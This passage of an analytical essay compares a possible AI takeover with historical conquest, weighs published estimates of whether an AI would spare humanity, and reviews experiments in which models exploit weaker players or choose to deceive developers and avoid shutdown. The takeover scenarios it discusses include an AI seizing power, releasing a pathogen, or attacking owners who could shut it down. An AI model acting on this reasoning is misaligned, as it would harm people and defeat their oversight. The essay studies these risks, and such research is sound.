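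Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine similarly argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that powerful organisations look after people because people offer a return on investment or can threaten their hold on power. Their main evidence is the rentier state, a country that lives on income from a resource such as oil and often does little for its population. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose their reason to tax it. But it overstates the case by claiming that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

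Oman is one of the exceptions that Drago and Laine discuss. Its resource income per person was about the same as Equatorial Guinea's between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. From 1971 to 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute Oman's welfare spending to its rulers' fear of revolt. This supports the view that an unproductive population can do well if it is dangerous enough. But Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make revolts hopeless, which would remove this protection.

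Norway is a more encouraging precedent. It was already a stable democracy with an honest civil service when it found oil, and its sovereign wealth fund now holds more than $300,000 per inhabitant. Norwegians share in the oil money because they are citizens, whether or not they are useful. Democracies also pay pensions to millions of people who will never work again. So the strong form of the argument, that governments neglect anyone who brings in no revenue, is wrong. But Norway's judges, police and tax officials are Norwegians. Voting protects pensioners only as long as officials carry out the results of elections, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to take over these officials' jobs.

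They compare a milder outcome for humanity to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America today, which have more tools for making and sharing art than ever before but little influence over the states around them. The comparison illustrates marginal survival well, but it leaves out the epidemics, killing and loss of nearly all their land that brought Indigenous peoples to this position.

### Land, oceans and sunlight

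Stock doubts that an AI would compete with people for territory. He expects it to prefer space because machines do best in a cold vacuum and badly in water. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares disagree in *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that the AI would start on Earth, where it could use the oceans to cool its computers and the ground as material for probes. Working around humanity would delay its expansion into space, and because the universe is expanding, every delay puts some galaxies permanently out of reach.

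Adhikari's contrast between subsistence herders and commercial ranchers suggests that the scale of an AI's ambitions would matter more than its preferred climate. An AI with modest goals would be like the herders, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it would be the last one built. If a company's AI escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, the company would call it a failure and build another. Developers earn more from systems that pursue hard problems tenaciously, and such systems can nearly always achieve a little more with a little more energy.

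Such an AI might eventually surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement that engineers call a Dyson sphere or swarm. This could darken Earth even if the AI never touched it. The share of sunlight at stake is easy to calculate. Earth intercepts a disc of light with area πr², where r is its radius. At Earth's distance from the Sun, d, all the sunlight passes through a sphere of area 4πd². Earth's share is therefore

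πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)².

Earth has a radius of 6.4 million metres and is 150 billion metres from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.55 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, or one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky and Soares give the same fraction, but the percentage they print beside it is 100 times too large.

The AI could lose more than this by leaving Earth its light, because collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does, so a hole in the swarm would not stay lined up with Earth by itself. The AI would have to keep adjusting the swarm or leave open the whole band through which Earth's light passes over a year. Leaving the band open would lose about one part in 23,000 of the Sun's light. The AI would also have to aim the collectors' waste heat away from Earth.

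Keeping people alive without their planet would take much less energy. Eight billion bodies at 100 watts each need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 220,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Producing food or running shelters would multiply that several times over, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of that sunlight.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that even a very weak preference for sparing humanity could lead an AI to do so, because it would give up so little. He guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend more than that on many causes, including the welfare of animals and respect for gods they don't believe in. He sees no good reason to be confident that an AI would care a million times less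 about the weak than humans do.

The historical protectors were far more generous than this argument needs. Brazil marked out about one part in 2,000 of the country for the Kawahiva. Britain spent 0.05 percent of its national income on suppressing the slave trade, which is half a million times one billionth.

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. He thinks it about 85 percent likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. It could care about them itself, or expect something in return from someone else who does.

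Greenblatt gives several reasons why a slight motive to spare people might not be enough. An impatient AI could regard even a month's delay as a serious loss. Several AIs might be racing one another to expand, so that any of them that stopped to protect people would lose much of what it could have gained. Or the AI might never get round to protecting them. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are very bad at carrying out tiny tasks that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. The British government's neglect of the camp on Flinders Island is a good example.

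Greenblatt combines these into a 25 percent chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15 percent chance that it kills everyone. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and a small chance that the AI actively wants people dead, he estimates about a 25 percent chance of extinction and an expected death toll of about half of all living people. A slight motive to spare people might also lead only to very limited survival, with people confined to a shelter smaller than any reserve a government has imposed while the oceans boil.

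Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI would not spare humanity merely because doing so took few resources. Keeping 41 stones in the house would take almost no effort, yet nobody does it, and few people give the nearest anthill the sugar that would keep it well fed. Yudkowsky also compares the AI to the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of sunlight is equivalent to $77 of that fortune, and Arnault won't send a stranger $77 merely because he would never miss it. (The wider band of open sky is equivalent to about $7 million.) Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI would spare humanity only if it preferred that to everything else it could do with the same energy. In *So there’s at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone.

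Both sides agree that an all-powerful AI with no motive to keep humans alive would kill them, which Greenblatt thinks would probably happen as a by-product of its expansion. They disagree about how likely the AI is to have a slight motive to spare humans, and the outcome depends heavily on that estimate. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay put it at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If Greenblatt's 85 percent became 15, and a slight motive still sufficed four times in five, the chance that expansion kills most people would be 88 percent. Nobody has measured the likelihood of such a motive, so all these totals are guesses. The stones and the anthill are weak evidence that it is low, because nobody cares about 41 stones in particular, whereas humans would be the AI's makers and would feature in nearly everything it learned from.

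A better objection, from Soares, is that there are many ways to care about weaker beings, and few of them would give people a life they wanted. He suspects that humans who met a young alien species would want to teach it friendship before granting its wishes. The residential schools for Native children support his argument. An AI with strong ideas about how people ought to be could absorb humanity in a similar way, and Greenblatt counts being rewired without consent as a kind of death.

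### Threats and bargains

A far stronger AI would have little to fear from people except the rival AI that Soares worries they might build. Like the Carthaginians, people could not credibly promise never to rearm, but the AI could guard them instead of killing them. Two AI guards for every person, each using as much power as a human body, would need 1,600 gigawatts in total. An AI that cared even slightly about people could easily spare that much power, so once its rule was secure, it would probably have little security reason to kill them.

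The earlier struggle for control is more dangerous. A moderately powerful AI is strong enough to frighten people, and they are a threat to it because its owners can shut it down or retrain it whenever they like. Salib and Goldstein model this as a simple game in which attacking means trying to destroy or permanently disempower the other side.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves humans alone |
|---|---|---|
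| Humans attack | 1,000 for each side | Humans 5,000, AI 0 |
| Humans leave the AI alone | Humans 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 for each side |

Salib and Goldstein believe current law creates a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI by treating every AI as property. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the AI attacks, humans get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If the AI leaves them alone, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back.

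They propose to give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. They argue that a right not to be shut down would be much less useful, because the AI couldn't trust humans to keep respecting it as AIs grew more capable. A contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work either, since after a breach nobody would be left to sue. Instead, the two sides could trade repeatedly on a small scale. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a cancer. If both sides expect to gain enough from future trade, neither wants to destroy the other.

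With the payoffs above, peace becomes the better reply to peace when trade adds more than 2,000 to each side's 3,000. Fighting remains the better reply to an attack, so the two sides also have to trust each other. If the AI becomes so strong that it can seize all 6,000 without damage or risk, peace is better for it only if trade with humans adds more than 3,000. The required gain therefore rises as the AI gets stronger, while human work probably becomes less valuable to it. Salib and Goldstein accept that a high-power system may need nothing from humans, and aim their proposal at the wide range of abilities below that level.

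This seems a sensible proposal while law still binds both sides, but such bargains have a poor record once it no longer does. According to Kokotajlo, Cortés made his final assault on the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies, who resented Aztec rule. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. People who helped one AI against another, or against other people, would need some reason to expect better treatment once that AI had won.

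Outsiders occasionally made a stronger party keep its word or stop killing, as the British navy did with Brazil's slave traders. An AI that ruled the Earth would have no such outsiders nearby. Greenblatt suggests that it might spare humans in the hope that aliens who cared about them would reward it, or through acausal trade, a bargain between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other's choices. These possibilities are hard to rule out, but nobody can sensibly plan around them.

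### Where the comparison with conquest fails

Conquerors and the people they conquered have always belonged to one species and could have families together, as Roman soldiers and provincial women did. An AI can't marry or have children with the people it defeats, so it can't absorb them in the oldest way. It also doesn't need air, crops or a mild climate. Settlers who ruined the land harmed themselves too, but an AI could keep operating after making Earth uninhabitable for humans.

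Unlike the Europeans who reached the Americas, an AI would carry no infections, but it could deliberately release an engineered pathogen without any danger of catching it.

AI workers can also be copied, unlike a conqueror's subjects. Jamaica's planters had to buy each replacement for an enslaved worker, whereas an AI could replace an AI worker for the price of the computing power. Nearly every people that survived without arms or trade had defenders inside the dominant group, as the peoples of Spanish America had Las Casas. Copying may remove this protection. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies with identical goals might behave as a single decision-maker, in which case a helpless population would have no faction to appeal to.

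If there were several AIs with different goals, one of them might take humanity's side. But Christiano thinks conflict among AIs is the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover, because an AI at war with its equals would risk losing if it moved slowly or left resources unused. Among humans, rivalry between powerful groups has sometimes helped weaker ones, but not always. The Cold War helped Germany and Japan recover, whereas the Inca lost even though Pizarro's men fought a civil war among themselves while conquering Peru.

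The most hopeful difference is that people are building the stronger party. The Yuki had no influence over what ranchers wanted, and the Moriori could appeal to their invaders only after the invasion had begun. AI developers choose the training data and decide which behaviour to reward, so they have some control over whether the AI counts humans as members of its community. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that training on human data, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might leave an AI about as unwilling to let humanity die out as people would be to exterminate a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. It still predicts that humans will permanently lose control of their future. Developers' control is also limited, since Salib and Goldstein report that nobody yet knows how to make sure an AI pursues the goals its makers intended.

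## Whether AI trained on human writing would repeat these patterns

Developers first shape a large language model by training it to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, which includes a great deal about conquest. From this writing, the model could learn a course of action along with the reasons people gave for it.

In this first stage, called pretraining, every wrong guess leads to small adjustments in the model's internal numbers. Its guesses improve when those numbers reflect who is writing and in what circumstances. A rancher's letter about stolen cattle continues differently from a historian's chapter about the same theft, so the model learns many kinds of speaker and the reasons typical of each. A second stage, post-training, makes one character the default, usually a helpful assistant.

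### Deeds and judgments in the same text

The written record contains conquerors' justifications, victims' testimony and later condemnation, often on the same page. Adhikari quotes H. L. Hall's remark about nits and lice to condemn it, so a model trained on Adhikari's article would learn both Hall's reasoning and Adhikari's condemnation of it.

These voices are not equally common. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) points out that surviving texts over-represent literate and well-connected people. Prejudice also appears in old books on other subjects. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) observes that early twentieth-century descriptions of non-European places tend to slide into generalisations about race. However, *Meaning and Understanding in the Mind of A Language Model* notes that most training text comes from the last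 few years. It therefore probably contains more modern condemnation of conquest than writing by the conquerors themselves, while the victims' testimony remains scarce.

A model knows a script if it can explain why Cleon wanted to kill the men of Mytilene. It voices the script if it argues for the massacre when a user asks it to play Cleon. It acts on the script if it has power over a weaker group and treats that group as Cleon wanted to treat the Mytileneans. Most of the evidence is about whether models know or voice scripts. *Chronologic* (2026), for example, tests whether models can answer like "an Indian historian in the 1920s", but not how they would govern India.

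### Models trained only on old texts

Researchers have recently trained models on historical writing alone, which largely removes the later condemnation. For *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on 136,302 documents from 1800 to 1875, more than a third of them parliamentary or legal. They then mapped how closely the model associated fifty terms about civilisation and empire. It placed "progress" near "dominion", "conquest", "empire" and "missionary", whereas a modern model placed it near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

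This shows which words often appeared together in Victorian print, but it is weak evidence of anything like an opinion. The two models were of different types, and the historical one was not very capable. For example, it continued a prompt about a computer by describing an enlarged lung full of pus.

Polish models trained on texts from before 1918 give a clearer example of a script that depends on the prompt. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports how two of them continued the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia". The smaller model produced a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spread drunkenness. The larger one imitated a demographic study with invented figures, including 700,000 foreign Jews in a province for which it also gave a total of 82,000. After a neutral opening about news from Warsaw, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. These are single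 samples, but they suggest that a model can learn a hostile script without producing it on every subject.

The largest of these historical models, talkie, has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931 (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026, *Introducing talkie*). Yakura and colleagues had it complete sentences on moral questions. One completion described marriage between people of different races as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Some of the 121 participants who talked to it noticed that its answers endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups. California's settlers, who had democracy for themselves, were inconsistent in the same way.

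Talkie, which is meant to represent 1930, has some modern influence because its makers used the modern model Claude to grade its answers and hold practice conversations with it. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to avoid such influence by fine-tuning their model on answers built almost entirely from words in the historical passages. A model like theirs would be better for testing what a model learns about subject peoples from old texts alone.

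### Models given power over weaker ones

Simulations in which models pursue rival interests are still mostly small, and many have only two participants, according to *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026). In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) studied unequal power using a game that economists had run with people. Four copies of the same model draw on a shared pool of $120 for up to 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 remains. In one version, three copies are peasants, who can each take up to $30. The fourth is a king, who moves last and can take everything left.

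Each player earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what remains at the end of the round. Suppose the peasants take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who also takes $15 earns 5 from that and 15 from the remaining $60, or 20 in all. The pool then recovers fully, so he can earn 240 over the whole game. A king who seizes all $75 earns 25 once and nothing afterwards, so he earns more by seizing everything only in the last round.

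Most of the models destroyed the pool anyway. The table gives the results for six of the eleven.

| Model | Games that lasted 12 rounds, equal players | Games that lasted 12 rounds, with a king | Average rounds survived with a king | King's average share of what the peasants left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 12.0 | 30% |
| o3 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 7.2 | 42% |
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 3.8 | 38% |
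| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.0 | 40% |
| o4-mini | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.2 | 90% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 | 96% |

The gap between test answers and actions was clearest in GPT-4o-mini. It chose a sustainable amount to take in all 50 questions of a separate test, but as king it took nearly everything in the first round. Shrewd exploiters such as Sparta's citizens wanted the helots' rent every year, whereas these kings ruined themselves along with their peasants, like the impatient rulers in the labour model. Greater capability did not reliably help, since GPT-5 did worse as king than the older GPT-4o.

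In another version, the king could lie to the peasants about the size of the pool. GPT-4o then kept the pool going in three games out of five. Human readers judged its reasoning to be considerate of others in 90 percent of samples when it played an ordinary king, but in only 50 percent when it played a king who could lie. They read about ten samples of each, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

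Borah's game shows that some models treat weaker players badly when nothing stops them. It can't show whether the models would spare a population for the reasons conquerors did, because the peasants produce nothing the king needs and cannot revolt, and he cannot get rid of them.

### Stories about AI

If an AI ruled over people, the closest match to its situation in its training text might be a story about an AI takeover rather than the history of Cortés, whose position was somewhat different. *llms roleplay characters* points out that developers of the first chatbots had only fictional robots as written examples of how an AI behaves. Models now train on much text about language models, and there is some evidence that they behave as that text describes.

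*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model that differed in what they read about AI. The researchers generated millions of documents, including news articles, research papers and science fiction, in which an AI behaved well or badly in a high-stakes situation. These documents made up about 1 percent of the training text for two of the models. All four models then answered questions in which an AI had two options, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option before any post-training.

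| Training text | Questions on situations covered by the new documents | Questions on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The second column of results matters more because the researchers had written the new documents around the questions in the first. In the second column's unfamiliar situations, good examples still improved the model's behavior, but bad examples had no effect. All four models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose misaligned options 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text. The model trained on bad examples also did better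 than the ordinary one, so bad examples do not necessarily make a model behave worse.

The documents about good behaviour often described an AI that considered the harmful option and rejected it for stated reasons. The historical record sometimes shows people doing the same, as in the Athenian debate over Mytilene. If the result also held for conquest, developers would gain more by adding accounts that explain why strong groups held back than by deleting what conquerors wrote.

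That is a large extrapolation, because the models were small, they only picked between two written options, and the questions were about how an AI would act towards its developers, not how it would treat a conquered people. Tice and colleagues also left out reinforcement learning, which leading developers now use heavily. It rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and might weaken anything the model picked up from stories.

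### A letter to a future AI

Some people have tried to put the case for sparing humanity into AI training data. Chakrabarti (2025), a research student at Goldsmiths in London, published a letter to future AIs that revises a 2023 appeal by James Miller and three co-authors. Chakrabarti repeats the arguments that sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources and that aliens might care how it treated us, and adds that an AI could not easily bring people back once they were gone and might be in a simulation designed to test it.

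Chakrabarti says the attempt is probably "quixotic". The letter concedes that a superintelligent AI would already know these arguments and might be able to refute them. It also admits that humans have not always treated weaker creatures well, and it calls its own reply, that humanity is a work in progress, inadequate.

The experiments give two further reasons for doubt. Tice and colleagues needed millions of documents to make up 1 percent of the training text, and this is a single letter. Their documents also described AIs behaving well, whereas the letter mostly offers an AI self-interested reasons. An AI that cared only about those reasons would lose its reason to care about people once it was confident it was not in a simulation and no aliens were watching.

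### Which voice would prevail

One might expect post-training to make a model sound like writers who condemn conquest, and in conversation it largely seems to. Yakura and colleagues gave their comparison group a modern model, GPT-5.5, and some participants thought it stressed equality and preventing harm so much that it had a liberal bias.

An AI might instead imitate conquerors when its situation resembles conquest, much as one phrase brought out the tavern-keeper's voice. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a result that Anthropic researchers published in 2025, in which standard post-training made a misaligned model behave safely in chat-like exchanges, but the model still misbehaved when carrying out tasks. This result is relevant because an AI that governed people would be carrying out tasks.

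Both expectations could be reasonable, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose 2 percent of a model's relevant training text is in a conqueror's voice and the rest condemns conquest. Suppose also that a situation, such as someone reporting raids and asking for orders, is 50 times as common in the conqueror's texts as in the rest. The odds that the model responds in the conqueror's voice are then 0.02/0.98 × 50, or about even. If post-training lowers the model's initial probability of using that voice from 2 percent to 0.02 percent, the probability in the same situation is only about 1 percent. The outcome depends on how thoroughly post-training suppresses the voice and how strongly the situation evokes it, and nobody has measured either for conquest.

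Training an AI to imitate people who argued for mercy might not be enough, because it could also adopt their reasons. Diodotus wanted to spare the Mytileneans because they would be useful, and Leutwein made much the same argument about the Herero. An AI that reasoned this way but had no need of people could reach the opposite conclusion. It would be safer if it had learned from Las Casas, who thought conquest was wrong even when it was profitable.

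### A more direct test

None of these experiments tests how a model's choice to spare or destroy a weaker population depends on the value of that population's labour, the threat it poses and the cost of its upkeep. A suitable test would put a model in charge of a simulated territory with a helpless or rebellious minority and vary these three factors separately. The table gives one possible set of values, where each entry is what the ruler gains or loses per person, per period, by letting the minority live.

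| Output per person | Upkeep per person | No danger of revolt | Danger worth 0.2 per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 | −0.5 |

A ruler that cared only about income and could remove the minority at almost no expense would do so in the three cases with negative values. A model that had thoroughly learned the condemnation of conquest would spare the minority in all eight cases. The model should also be able to choose confinement, absorption or self-government, since conquerors had more than two options.

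Researchers could test whether the setting prompts a model to repeat a learned pattern by presenting the same numbers as a colonial frontier, as an AI governing humans, and as a management problem with invented names. If the model removed the minority more often in the frontier version, the wording would be responsible, because the payoffs would be identical. The three framings bring the total to 24 versions. Distinguishing a removal rate of 10 percent from one of 20 percent takes about 200 runs per version, or 4,800 in total, whereas Borah ran each game five times per model.

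Researchers should also ask the model separately what a ruler ought to do and compare its answer with its conduct. Testing the effect of the training text would need a comparison model, and Levine and colleagues have already trained one with the same design as talkie on modern web pages. If talkie removed the minority more often than that model did, the most likely reason would be the difference in their training text.
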